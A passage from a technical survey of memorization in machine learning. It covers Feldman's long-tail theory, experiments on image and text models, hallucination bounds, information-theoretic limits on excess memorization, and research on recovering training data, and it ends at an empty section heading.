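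Feldman replied that nearly all of the regularized networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. Since the average memorization score equals the generalization gap, those networks had an average score of roughly 0.2 or more. The only exceptions were two methods that corrupt the input images, which lowered training accuracy to around 97%. As these methods reduced the networks' ability to fit random labels, test accuracy fell too.

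The reply is convincing about what the experiment measured. Fitting 50,000 arbitrary labels takes far more memorization than fitting the unusual minority of true labels, and a network can lose much of its ability to fit arbitrary labels while keeping enough to fit the unusual true ones. The pattern for the two exceptions fits Feldman's theory but is too little evidence to confirm it.

Becker and colleagues intervened more directly by penalizing a network whenever their extra layer predicted the random labels correctly. On ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced random-label accuracy to chance, but training accuracy stayed the same and test accuracy fell. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore grew, so by Feldman's measure the CIFAR-100 networks memorized more of their true labels. The penalty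 made individual images harder to tell apart but didn't stop the network from fitting their labels.

The ImageNet result is a better challenge, because there the gap shrank while accuracy improved. It is still consistent with the theorem, because the theorem compares a learner with the best possible one, and the unpenalized network fell short of that. That network may also have memorized some wrong labels, since the penalty helped substantially when the researchers added label noise. Nor did the penalty stop the network from memorizing. It applied only to the last of twelve layers, and random-label accuracy rose in several earlier ones. When the researchers penalized all twelve layers, the improvement disappeared.

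The penalty helped only when the network trained on a large fraction of ImageNet. On a long-tailed version of the dataset, penalized networks could no longer recognize the classes with few examples, as the long-tail argument predicts.

### Harmless and necessary memorization

Results on "benign overfitting" show that in some problems a learner can fit all its training data, noise included, and still predict about as well as any other. This is weaker than Feldman's claim that memorization is necessary, which requires that every learner that avoids memorizing does worse. In these problems, some learners that avoid it do at least as well.

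The linear regression model of Cheng and colleagues contains both effects. In the earlier example, with twice as many features as examples and a noise variance of 0.01, the lowest possible prediction error is about 0.51 if the features are independent and have equal variance. Most of that error arises because the examples are too few to determine all the weights. Their formulas give these values for large datasets:

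| Learner | Training error | Added prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with slight regularization | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Perfect fit with the smallest weights | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Best learner whose training error is at least 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0017 |
| Stronger regularization, until training error reaches 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.011 |

The perfect fit is benign because it adds almost nothing to the prediction error. A training error as large as the noise gives worse predictions than a perfect fit. The best predictions therefore require fitting the noise closely enough to bring the training error below the noise level, even though this model has no long tail.

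Memorization is necessary in this setting, but avoiding it can add little error, since 0.0017 is about a third of one percent of the total. The lower bound is also uninformative when some combinations of features hardly vary, and the researchers left classification as an open problem. They suggest that low label noise helps explain why fitting all the training data works so well on standard benchmarks, whose curators often removed images that annotators disagreed about. The long tail may also contribute.

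### How much accuracy is enough

In Feldman's theorem, memorization is necessary only for near-optimal error. The requirement loosens steadily, with no threshold, as a developer accepts more error. In the Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations and ten classes, capping every memorization score at γ adds at least (0.9 − γ) × 8 percentage points to the error. A developer who can accept one extra point still needs scores of up to about 0.78, while accepting about 7 points removes the need to memorize singletons.

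The theorem's optimum also assumes a fixed dataset, and a developer may be able to make up the lost accuracy by collecting more data. In Feldman's figures for 5,000 subpopulations, even the best unrestricted learner has an error of 11.3% with 10,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, a learner that caps every score at 0.5 can reach 3.3%, though an unrestricted one reaches 1.8%.

An average can also obscure how unevenly errors are distributed. In the example with 50,000 subpopulations, a cap of 0.5 adds 3.2 percentage points to the average error rate, all from the 8% of new cases whose subpopulation appeared once in training. The error rate for those cases rises from zero to 40%.

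## Experiments on whether memorized examples improve accuracy

Nobody can check the long-tail theorem directly on real data, because it depends on the frequencies of subpopulations that no one can list. Its consequences are easier to test. If the theorem describes real datasets, networks should memorize many labels, accuracy on new data should fall when the memorized examples are removed from training, and many test examples should each depend on a single training example. Feldman and Zhang tested these predictions on three image datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*.

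### Estimating memorization by retraining

Training is random, so estimating one example's memorization score requires training many networks with the example and many without it. For a standard error of 0.1, each example needs its own set of about a hundred training runs without it, which makes five million runs for 50,000 images. Training one network on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, took about four hours on a single graphics processor, so five million runs would have taken over 2,000 years.

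Feldman and Zhang avoided this by using every network to score every image. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images, so each image was used to train about 2,800 networks and left out for about 1,200. An image's estimated score is the share of networks trained on it that label it correctly minus the share of the other networks that do. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.02. They also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2,000 on ImageNet.

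The same networks also show how much a training image helps with a particular test image:

influence of i on j = Pr[a model trained with image i labels test image j correctly] − Pr[a model trained without image i labels test image j correctly]

An image's memorization score is its influence on itself. These estimates come from networks trained on 70% of the data, where each image has fewer similar images than in the full dataset. They may therefore overstate how many labels a network memorizes when it trains on all the data.

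### Removing the memorized images

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled, while many of those near 0 were clearly typical. Retraining networks without the high-scoring 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when a random 32% was removed.

The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the test does not isolate the effect of memorization. A random third of the images also contains a third of the memorized ones. The memorized group includes mislabelled images, and removing those should improve accuracy, which hides some of the value of the atypical images. Removing an image also deprives the network of everything else it could have learned from it, whereas the theorem concerns a learner that keeps the example but does not fit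 its label.

Feldman and Zhang used influence for a more precise test. They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in those pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
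| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

The last column matters most for the theory, because a training image that is the only one to help a test image is like a singleton.

They then retrained CIFAR-100 networks without the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Removing 15,000 random images instead lowered it by a little under four points. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images had therefore improved accuracy almost only on the test images paired with them, as Feldman's model predicts.

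This is the study's strongest result, but the selection of images inflates it somewhat, because the removed images were the ones that happened to have partners in this test set. With a new test set, the same thousand images would probably affect accuracy less, and other memorized images would affect it more.

Three other network architectures memorized largely the same images as the main one, and differences in what they memorized corresponded to differences in their accuracy. This suggests that the data largely determine which examples networks memorize.

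### How far the image results go

Some of the benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. When an influence exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, and CIFAR-100 is known for its near-duplicates. Memorizing a label is bound to help if the test set contains practically the same picture, but a user's next photograph is unlikely to match one in the training set so closely. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar subjects in unrelated photographs. The loss of 2.54 points includes the effects of both kinds of pair.

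The benefit also looks small compared with the amount of memorization. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, but at most 6% of them had a partner in the test set. This is partly because the test set is only a fifth the size of the training set. In the Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations, a singleton's subpopulation has an average frequency of 0.47/n. A test set a fifth the size of the training set would therefore contain a partner for roughly 9% of singletons, which is not far above the CIFAR-100 figure.

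The ImageNet results fit the prediction less well. If the memorized images behaved like the singletons in the Zipf example, the same calculation would give about 7,500 pairs, more than four times as many as the study found. Many of the memorized images must have been outliers or labelling mistakes, or else helped too little to pass the threshold of 0.15. The theorem allows for useless memorization, but the experiment doesn't show that a learner had to do this much of it to benefit from the useful examples.

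On MNIST, memorized examples have almost no effect on accuracy, as the theory would predict. People write the ten digits in a limited number of ways, and the dataset has thousands of examples of each digit, so few subpopulations are rare. A developer therefore can't infer from the ImageNet results that memorization matters for another task without knowing how varied that task's data are.

### Where in the network memorization happens

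Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and kept its features, the numbers it computes for each image just before its last layer. They then trained only a new last layer 4,000 times, each time on a random 70% of the data. This was 720 times faster, and it would have given similar scores if networks memorized labels mainly in the last layer.

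Retraining only the last layer almost completely failed to detect memorization. Only 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. Test accuracy was 75.8%, about the same as for the original network and well above the 72.3% that whole networks reached when trained on 70% of the data. The original network had already trained on every image, so its features placed even unusual images close to others of their class. A new last layer could then label such an image correctly without having trained on it.

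Most of the memorization was therefore in the features. Replacing a network's last layer, as developers often do when they adapt it to a new task, would leave most of what it had memorized in place. The experiment treats all the earlier layers as one block, so it does not show which of them matter.

### Tests on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They adapted a small pretrained language model to each task with 7,000 to 10,000 examples. They then used a single model to estimate how its prediction on an example would change if that example counted slightly less in training, which avoided retraining thousands of models. Li and colleagues caution that this kind of estimate becomes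 less accurate in deep networks, but on CIFAR-10 it showed the same pattern that retraining had shown for images.

The most memorized reviews were unusual. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative reviews and 15% in the least memorized tenth. Many of these reviews praised part of a film before condemning the whole, and the words that contributed most to memorization were those that suggested the wrong label. In the sentence task, one of the most memorized examples required the model to connect "keyboard" with "piano", a pair that occurs only twice in the training data.

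Removing the most memorized 30% of the reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70 points. The results on the other two tasks went in the same direction. The effects are small, though. The review test set has 1,821 sentences, so removing the most memorized reviews caused about 26 additional errors and removing random ones caused about 13.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) studies models that generate text, and measures memorization of a whole document instead of a label. A document's counterfactual memorization is the share of its tokens that models predict correctly from the preceding text when they trained on the document, minus the share when they did not. If models that trained on a news report predict 60% of its tokens correctly and other models predict 35%, the report scores 0.25.

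The researchers took about two million documents from each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. The highest scores went to oddly formatted text, such as passages in capital letters, lists and mixtures of languages. Reports of specific events came next. Pages built from a common template scored low, because a model can learn the template from the other pages. Among news articles with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), even though repetition makes a model more likely to recite a text.

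The study only weakly supports the idea that this memorization is useful. Any single training document had almost no influence on a typical held-out document. The strongest influences were between nearly identical texts. The influence was 0.12 between two websites' copies of a report about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI, and 0.036 between two differently worded reports of a turkey recall. Influence also dropped for training documents with memorization scores above 0.4, many of which may be poor-quality text that doesn't help with other documents.

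The models also trained for 60 epochs, although their accuracy on held-out text began to fall after about five. So much of the measured memorization built up while they were getting worse at predicting new text. The models had only about 112 million parameters, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues suspect that larger models would show influence between documents that have the same meaning but different wording.

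Ghosh and colleagues compared two training schemes of their own with models that trained mainly on a third of the strings, selected by how well a reference model predicted them. The two schemes produced both lower loss on unseen strings and less memorization. This shows that a model can memorize more in ordinary training than it needs to predict well. The result does not contradict the theorem where the strings follow the rules of an artificial grammar, because a model that has learned the rules can predict strings it has never seen.

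### Facts that appear once

The theorem applies better to arbitrary facts, such as the name of a village choir's treasurer, than to grammar. A model that has not memorized the name can only guess, look it up or decline to answer. Earlier research established that models recall facts better when they are larger and the facts are more common. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines both factors in a single formula.

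Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected singletons to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model. They consider a model that writes without a prompt and has learned from n error-free documents, each stating at most one arbitrary fact. The monofact rate is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by n. For at least 99% of training sets, their simplest bound is:

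hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies of the statements it makes. The third term is usually negligible because there are far more possible false statements than true ones. With a million training facts, the last term is 0.007. If 20% of those facts appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model will make false statements at least 19% of the time.

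Turing and Good's principle implies that if the monofact rate is 20%, about 20% of future facts will be missing from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% probability to statements outside its training data. Nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods, because the false statements far outnumber the true ones and the model can't distinguish between them.

The bound applies to every algorithm, including one that memorizes all its training facts perfectly. It uses facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how much the model has never seen, so it doesn't show that failing to memorize them makes a model do worse. The bound also becomes uninformative, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, once the training set is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements it does not contain.

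*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". It reduces writing true statements to judging whether a statement is valid. A model can serve as such a judge by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Apart from correction terms, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice this judge's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random errors. No judge can do well on birthdays missing from the training data, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

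A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. One that only repeated random training documents would never say anything false if the documents were accurate, but it would be a poor model of language. It is more useful for a model to admit ignorance, which developers can encourage in training after pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models do this too rarely because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher.

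Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate changes with the monofact rate. They trained simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with hallucination growing more slowly than the monofact rate.

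The researchers also repeated as little as 5% of the training data to make models overconfident about some facts. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight tests on larger language models. Stronger memorization reduced errors here by shifting probability towards statements the models had learned well, not by teaching them facts they would otherwise have missed.

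### More facts than a model can hold

In Feldman's model, a learner can memorize every singleton without any tradeoff, but real language models have limited capacity. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that the number of bits a model can memorize grows in proportion to its number of parameters, even when the training sequences have no structure. Earlier work cited in *Predictable Confabulations* estimated that models can store roughly two bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, a model with 110 million parameters could hold about 27 megabytes of facts.

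Facts compete for this space with everything else that reduces training loss, and a model may not memorize rare ones at all. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorized almost none of them, even after extensive training, but above that share it memorized them rapidly. The paper's explanation is that a model of limited size minimizes its total loss by using its capacity where it reduces loss most, so a small change in the mixture can lead it to memorize a whole category of facts that it otherwise would not.

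In the Apple paper *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found that a model trained on more facts than it can hold ends up recalling fewer than it has room for. The shortfall is worse when the frequencies of the facts follow a power law, as they do in a long tail.

Their remedy is to remove some facts from the training data and even out how often the others occur. They use the model's loss to drop facts that take up space without being learnable and to give more weight to rarer ones that the model can still learn. On partly artificial data, this raised accuracy on facts to the capacity limit. They also used this method to train a model with 110 million parameters from scratch on Wikipedia text. It memorized 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as the same model with ordinary training, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the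 full dataset.

A model that doesn't memorize these facts is less accurate on them, but that is almost true by definition, since recalling an arbitrary fact means having memorized it. The more informative result is that a model without enough capacity does better to give up some facts so that it can retain others, even though memorizing every singleton is optimal in Feldman's theoretical model when labels are correct. Giving up some facts doesn't necessarily protect privacy. The selection in *Cram Less to Fit More* depends on what the model can learn, so it could discard a private person's phone number or make the model more likely to remember it.

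## Memorizing whole examples, including irrelevant details

The long-tail theorem concerns only labels, which a model could memorize while retaining almost nothing else about its training examples. Brown and colleagues proved that, for some prediction tasks, every learner with near-optimal error stores most of the content of many training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

### Measuring what a model reveals

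The measure they use comes from information theory. The entropy of something unknown, written H, is the average number of bits it takes to describe it. A hundred tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of 100 bits. The mutual information between a training set X and a model M is the amount by which seeing M reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M)

Here H(X|M) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has seen the model. Even a model that has learned only general patterns reveals something about its training set, because the training set follows those patterns. To leave this part out, Brown and colleagues imagine an observer who already knows the distribution P that the data came from, but not which examples the learner received. What the model reveals to this observer is its excess memorization:

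I(X;M|P) = H(X|P) − H(X|M,P)

Suppose a model is trained on 100 tosses of a coin that an observer knows is fair. If the model records only that the results were roughly even, the observer learns almost nothing about the tosses from it. If it records the exact number of heads, the observer learns about 4.4 bits, because the count rules out some sequences. If it records the whole sequence, the observer learns all 100 bits, although the model predicts the next toss no better than in the other two cases.

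Memorizing whole examples is a stronger notion than memorizing labels. With 500 possible labels, memorizing one takes about 9 bits, however long the example is. Brown and colleagues proved that excess memorization grows with the length of the examples, so their result, unlike Feldman's original theorem, applies to the content of the examples and not only to their labels. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) therefore calls it "a stronger necessity".

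### Why a learner keeps irrelevant details

The hypercube cluster labelling task shows how a learner can need to memorize irrelevant details. Each example is a string of d binary features. Each subpopulation has fixed values for a small, randomly chosen set of features, and the other features take random values in each example. The learner must identify which subpopulation a new string belongs to. If it has seen only one example from a subpopulation, it cannot tell which features are fixed.

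In one version, d is 1,000, there are 500 subpopulations, and each fixes about 17% of the features. Two strings from the same subpopulation agree on about 585 features on average, compared with 500 for two strings from different subpopulations. Chance typically shifts these counts by about 16, so a learner that keeps whole examples can reliably pick the closest match. If the learner kept only 100 features per example, the averages would be 58.5 and 50, and chance would typically shift them by about 5. More than a dozen wrong subpopulations would typically look at least as similar as the right one.

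A learner that knew which features were fixed could store far less. Sixteen fixed features per subpopulation would keep the chance of a false match below 1%, and recording their positions and values takes only about 180 bits. Those bits would not be excess memorization, because they describe the distribution. A learner without this knowledge stores hundreds of irrelevant features only because it cannot tell them apart from the relevant ones.

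Brown and colleagues prove that, for a training set of n examples with d features each, every learner whose error is within a small constant of the optimum has excess memorization on the order of nd bits. The whole training set contains at most nd bits, so this is a fixed fraction of it. The bound applies to every algorithm and model type, so no compression method can avoid it without losing accuracy. In the bimodal example described earlier, the learner even has to store details of examples whose subpopulations will almost never come up again.

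For the hypercube task, the theorem's proof can account for at most about 72% of the singletons' content, though Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true figure is close to 100%. The theorem's general version, which allows unequal and unknown frequencies, relies on the erroneous step in Feldman's proof. The error does not affect Brown and colleagues' main results, which assume that all n subpopulations are equally common.

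### The next-symbol task

Their other task is closer to what a language model does. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, and the label is the next bit. The learner must then predict the next bit for a new example from the same subpopulation, cut off at a different random point.

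Brown and colleagues analyse the task as a game between two players. Alice receives one training example from each of several subpopulations, and Bob receives a new, unlabeled case from one of them. Alice sends Bob a single message, and he has to use it to predict the label of his case. Alice stands for the training algorithm, her message for the model, and Bob for a person who uses the model later.

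Any good learner gives Alice a good strategy for the game. She treats her examples as the singletons of a larger training set and makes up the rest herself, which she can do because the subpopulations are independent. She then runs the learner on the full set and sends Bob the resulting model. If the learner could do well while storing little, Alice could win with an uninformative message, so proving that she cannot also proves that any learner that does well must store a lot.

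In the simplest game there is one subpopulation and no noise. Alice holds (d + 1)/2 bits on average, counting the label. Slightly more than half the time, the bit Bob needs is among them, and otherwise he can only guess. Alice does not know which bit he will need, so her message has to let him work out any of them. If Bob's error rate is within ε of the best possible, he is wrong at most 2ε of the time when Alice holds the bit. A standard inequality then limits the average uncertainty that her message leaves about each bit to h(2ε), where h is the binary entropy function, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This gives

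I(X;M) ≥ (d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, h(0.02) is about 0.14, so the message must contain about 430 bits of information about an input that averages about 500 bits.

An observer who knows the distribution already knows the reference string, so these 430 bits are not excess memorization. Excess memorization arises when the data contain noise. Suppose each bit in the training data has a 10% chance of being wrong. A learner with one copy of a string cannot tell which bits are wrong, so it has to store the errors too. The observer can then use the model to learn where the errors were. When d = 1,000, this information amounts to about 235 bits for an average singleton, and a learner has to store nearly all of them as its prediction error approaches the optimum.

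The amount of memorization the theorem guarantees depends heavily on how close the learner's error rate is to the optimum. For 1,000 examples from 1,000 equally common subpopulations, it guarantees about 170 bits of excess memorization per singleton if the error rate is 0.1 percentage points above the optimum, and none if it is 1 point above. The bound may therefore not constrain a developer who accepts a slightly higher error rate, but this does not show that a learner with little memorization exists.

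### Recovering examples from trained classifiers

Brown and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the stored details. They generated hypercube data with 500 examples, 500 equally common subpopulations and 1,000 features, and trained two ordinary classifiers on it, logistic regression (a linear method) and a neural network with one hidden layer. The attacker knew a singleton's label and could query the classifier for the probability of that label on any string. Random guessing would recover half of the singleton's bits.

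One attack starts from a random string and goes through it feature by feature, each time keeping the value that makes the label more probable. The other tries both values of a feature in many random strings and takes a majority vote. The table shows averages over 20 trials.

| Classifier | Error on new cases from subpopulations seen once | Bits recovered feature by feature | Bits recovered by majority vote |
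|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.7% | 100.0% | 66.9% |
| Neural network | 6.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% |

The better attack on each classifier recovered over 97% of the bits. Neither attack needed access to the classifier's parameters. In one training run, the attacker could recover almost 90% of the singletons' bits from the neural network after about 750 updates. At that point, the network still misclassified nearly all new cases from the same subpopulations.

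Neither classifier was designed to store its training data. *The Fourth Quadrant* explains how a predictor can still do so when it uses the training examples themselves as its representation. The signal that the examples share helps with prediction, but the predictor also retains traces of each example's irrelevant details.

The experiment favoured the attacker because the data were artificial, each label belonged to a single subpopulation, and the attacker knew which labels had exactly one training example.

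### More examples of a kind mean less to store

The bounds so far apply to subpopulations with one training example and to two artificial kinds of data. Feldman and colleagues developed a more general method. They consider a single cluster of similar points and a learner that must decide whether a new point came from the cluster or from a background distribution. In their results, n is the number of training examples from that cluster.

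The method extends a basic fact about information. Suppose A and B are related, and someone produces M by looking only at B. Then M cannot contain more information about A than it does about B. This is the data processing inequality. A strong data processing inequality adds that M contains at most a fraction r of that information, where r is less than 1:

I(M;A) ≤ r × I(M;B)

The weaker the relation between A and B, the smaller r is. In the argument, A is a new point from the cluster, B is the training set and M is the model:

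1. The learner never sees the new point, so the model can contain information about it only through the training examples.
2. Accurate classification requires some information about new points. An error rate of 10% requires about 2.5 bits.
3. The new point resembles the training examples only weakly, so r is small. The model must therefore hold at least 2.5/r bits about the training examples.
4. Some of these bits describe the cluster itself. Another strong data processing inequality limits them to a fraction s of the total, so at least (1 − s) × 2.5/r bits are excess memorization.

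Suppose the points in a cluster scatter around a centre according to a bell curve, forming a Gaussian cluster. Each point has 10,000 coordinates, and two points from the same cluster have a correlation of 0.05 in each coordinate. One coordinate is little help on its own, but all of them together let a learner recognize the cluster from one example with an error rate below 1%. Here r is 0.05², or 0.0025, and s is 0.05. Even a learner with an error rate of 10% must hold about 960 bits of excess information about its one example.

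With more examples, the learner can average them to cancel some of the noise. The average resembles new points more closely, so r increases. With ten examples, the minimum in this case falls to about 96 bits. Feldman and colleagues derived such minimums for three kinds of cluster, each chosen so that one example is just enough to learn from, and found simple algorithms that nearly reach these minimums. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

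| Kind of cluster | Minimum excess memorization | What an algorithm near the minimum stores |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | d/n bits | about d/n coordinates of the average |
| Boolean (each feature leans slightly towards one value) | d/n bits | a majority vote on about d/n features |
| Sparse hypercube (the task of Brown and colleagues) | d/2²ⁿ bits | some of the features on which all examples agree |

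The algorithms for the first two kinds come close to the minimum up to about √d examples. For Boolean clusters, excess memorization drops to almost zero soon after that, because a majority vote then recovers the cluster's centre exactly. The sparse hypercube result holds only when n is at most a small multiple of log d.

With more examples, the required memorization falls much faster for the sparse hypercube than for Gaussian clusters, because the hypercube's irrelevant features are easy to identify. Any feature that differs between two examples must be irrelevant, so each additional example rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant features and roughly doubles the share of relevant features among those left. The number of features the learner must store is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so each new example cuts it to about a quarter. Going from one example to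 four reduces the minimum by a factor of 64, compared with a factor of 4 for Gaussian clusters.

All these figures are totals for the cluster. A learner that reaches the d/n minimum with ten examples stores about a tenth as much in total as it would with one, or on average about a hundredth as much per example. This supports the common observation that models retain less about a person whose data resemble many other people's.

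It also qualifies the earlier point that enough data removes the need to memorize labels, because a learner may still need to store the content of its examples. In the example with 5,000 equally common subpopulations and 43,000 training examples, almost no singletons remain, but a typical subpopulation still has only about nine examples. If the subpopulations are Gaussian clusters, an accurate learner must store on the order of d/9 bits about each. Feldman and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which each cluster's contribution to the total depends on how many examples it has.

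### Results for convex optimization

Other researchers have asked whether memorization is also necessary in stochastic convex optimization, a standard model of training in which the loss is bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A simple case is estimating the average of a cloud of points in d dimensions. To come within ε of the lowest possible loss, a good algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, regardless of d.

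The information it stores does depend on d. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved that for every accurate algorithm with a fixed number of examples, there is a distribution on which the algorithm stores information about the sample in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors. This is true even when the loss is the squared distance to a data point. Livni's bound also shrinks rapidly as the number of examples grows, but Feldman and colleagues believe this is mostly an artefact of the proof, since natural algorithms for the problem store on the order of d bits with any number of examples.

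A total in bits does not show how many examples a model has memorized. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) notes that a learner could satisfy Livni's bound by memorizing a single example with d bits of content. The paper therefore uses conditional mutual information, which pairs each training example with a decoy from the same distribution and measures how much the model reveals about which of the two the learner used, so each example can contribute at most one bit.

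By this measure, every accurate learner reveals on the order of 1/ε² bits for some distribution, provided the dimension is high enough. Attias and colleagues also constructed an efficient adversary that identifies on the order of 1/ε² training examples and rarely mistakes a new example for one of them. For a learner that uses no more data than it needs, this is a constant fraction of the training set. A learner with more data can train on a random subset and reveal nothing about the rest. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) proves a partial converse, that when conditional mutual information is low, an adversary that identifies many training examples must also mistake many new examples for training examples.

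Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, identified the error level below which this kind of memorization begins. For a range of problems that includes the usual Euclidean setting, it is essentially the lowest error that differential privacy allows. At or above that level, some algorithms keep an adversary from identifying even one example. Once the error is a logarithmic factor lower, every data-efficient learner exposes a constant fraction of its examples.

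They found no such sharp division in classification. In one example, the label depends on whether a number is above or below an unknown threshold. Differentially private algorithms cannot learn such thresholds in general, but other suitable algorithms can while exposing only a few of their examples. An accuracy target that rules out differential privacy therefore does not always force a learner to memorize.

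Identifying an example is also different from storing its content. Voitovych and colleagues observe that in their convex problems, a learner can store far less information than the training set contains, so the whole-example memorization that Brown and colleagues describe does not occur. Someone could use such a model to learn that a particular patient's record was in the training data, even though the model does not contain the record.

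### From clusters to language models

Feldman and colleagues connect their theorems to language models through embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent contexts. These embeddings form clusters. To predict the next token in a rare context, the model must solve the problem the theorems describe, recognizing the context's cluster from only a few members.

The proofs assume that clusters are independent, so knowing about one doesn't help the learner with another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this greatly simplifies natural language. For example, most of a village choir's web page follows the same grammar and layout as thousands of other pages, and a model can predict those parts without having seen the page. The bounds could apply only to the rest, such as names, dates and unusual phrasing. Brown and colleagues expect weaker bounds to hold without independence, as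 long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner cannot tell which is which.

The theorems also take the representation of the data as given, whereas a language model learns its embeddings from the same text. Those embeddings may already have discarded much of the irrelevant detail, leaving less to memorize. The model may also store an average of the meanings in a cluster, from which nobody could reconstruct a sentence. The Gaussian result makes it plausible that language models must retain some specific information about rare contexts, but it does not establish how much of that information is readable text.

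A model's size also limits how much it can memorize. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters can store two bits of facts in each, the estimate mentioned earlier, and trains on 16 trillion tokens. It then has room for one bit per thousand tokens, so it cannot store a constant fraction of its training set. If the theorems' assumptions held for its data, they would imply that its error on rare cases is well above the optimum, not that it has memorized them all.

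Nobody can check these points by computing I(X;M|P) for a real language model, because nobody knows the distribution of natural text, so researchers measure simpler quantities. For instance, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) counts the bits that a model's predictions save on the training labels compared with uniform guessing. With ten possible labels, a perfect prediction saves about 3.3 bits. This count includes predictions based on general patterns and leaves out the content of the inputs, so it does not measure excess memorization.

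Even where a model holds the information, recovering it may be infeasible. Mutual information does not account for computing time. A file encrypted with a public key contains all the information in the original, since unlimited computation could decode it, but in practice nobody without the private key can read it. Brown and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether an efficient attacker could recover training data.

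Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, show that an attacker can sometimes recover training examples by using a test that tells whether a given example was in the training set. If the attacker has a list of every example that could have been included, running the test on each one reconstructs part of the training set. However, the test must be extremely reliable. With 1,000 training examples and a list of 10 million candidates, a false alarm rate of one in 100 million would still produce at least one false alarm in up to a tenth of attacks.

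Real data have far too many possible examples to list. Levi and Dagan avoid this problem by using a distribution with a manageable number of categories, each containing an enormous number of possible examples. Their attack produces one candidate per category. For every accurate learner in their convex setting, some distribution of this kind lets the attack recover a constant fraction of the training examples exactly, in a reasonable time. But the attacker designs the distribution and knows its parameters, which isn't possible when attacking a language model. The result rules out a general guarantee that accurate learners resist reconstruction, but it doesn't establish how vulnerable a model trained on ordinary text is.

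The number of bits is also a poor guide to the harm that recovery could do. A ten-digit phone number is only about 33 bits, but a model that retains the treasurer's number from the choir's web page could do more harm than one that retains only the much longer concert programme.

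## Verbatim memorization in language models

Most evidence about memorization in language models comes from tests such as checking whether a model correctly continues a text from its training data. This evidence fits the theorems poorly, because they imply that an accurate learner has to memorize singletons, whereas most of the text that researchers recover from language models occurred many times in the training data.

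### Measuring memorization from outputs

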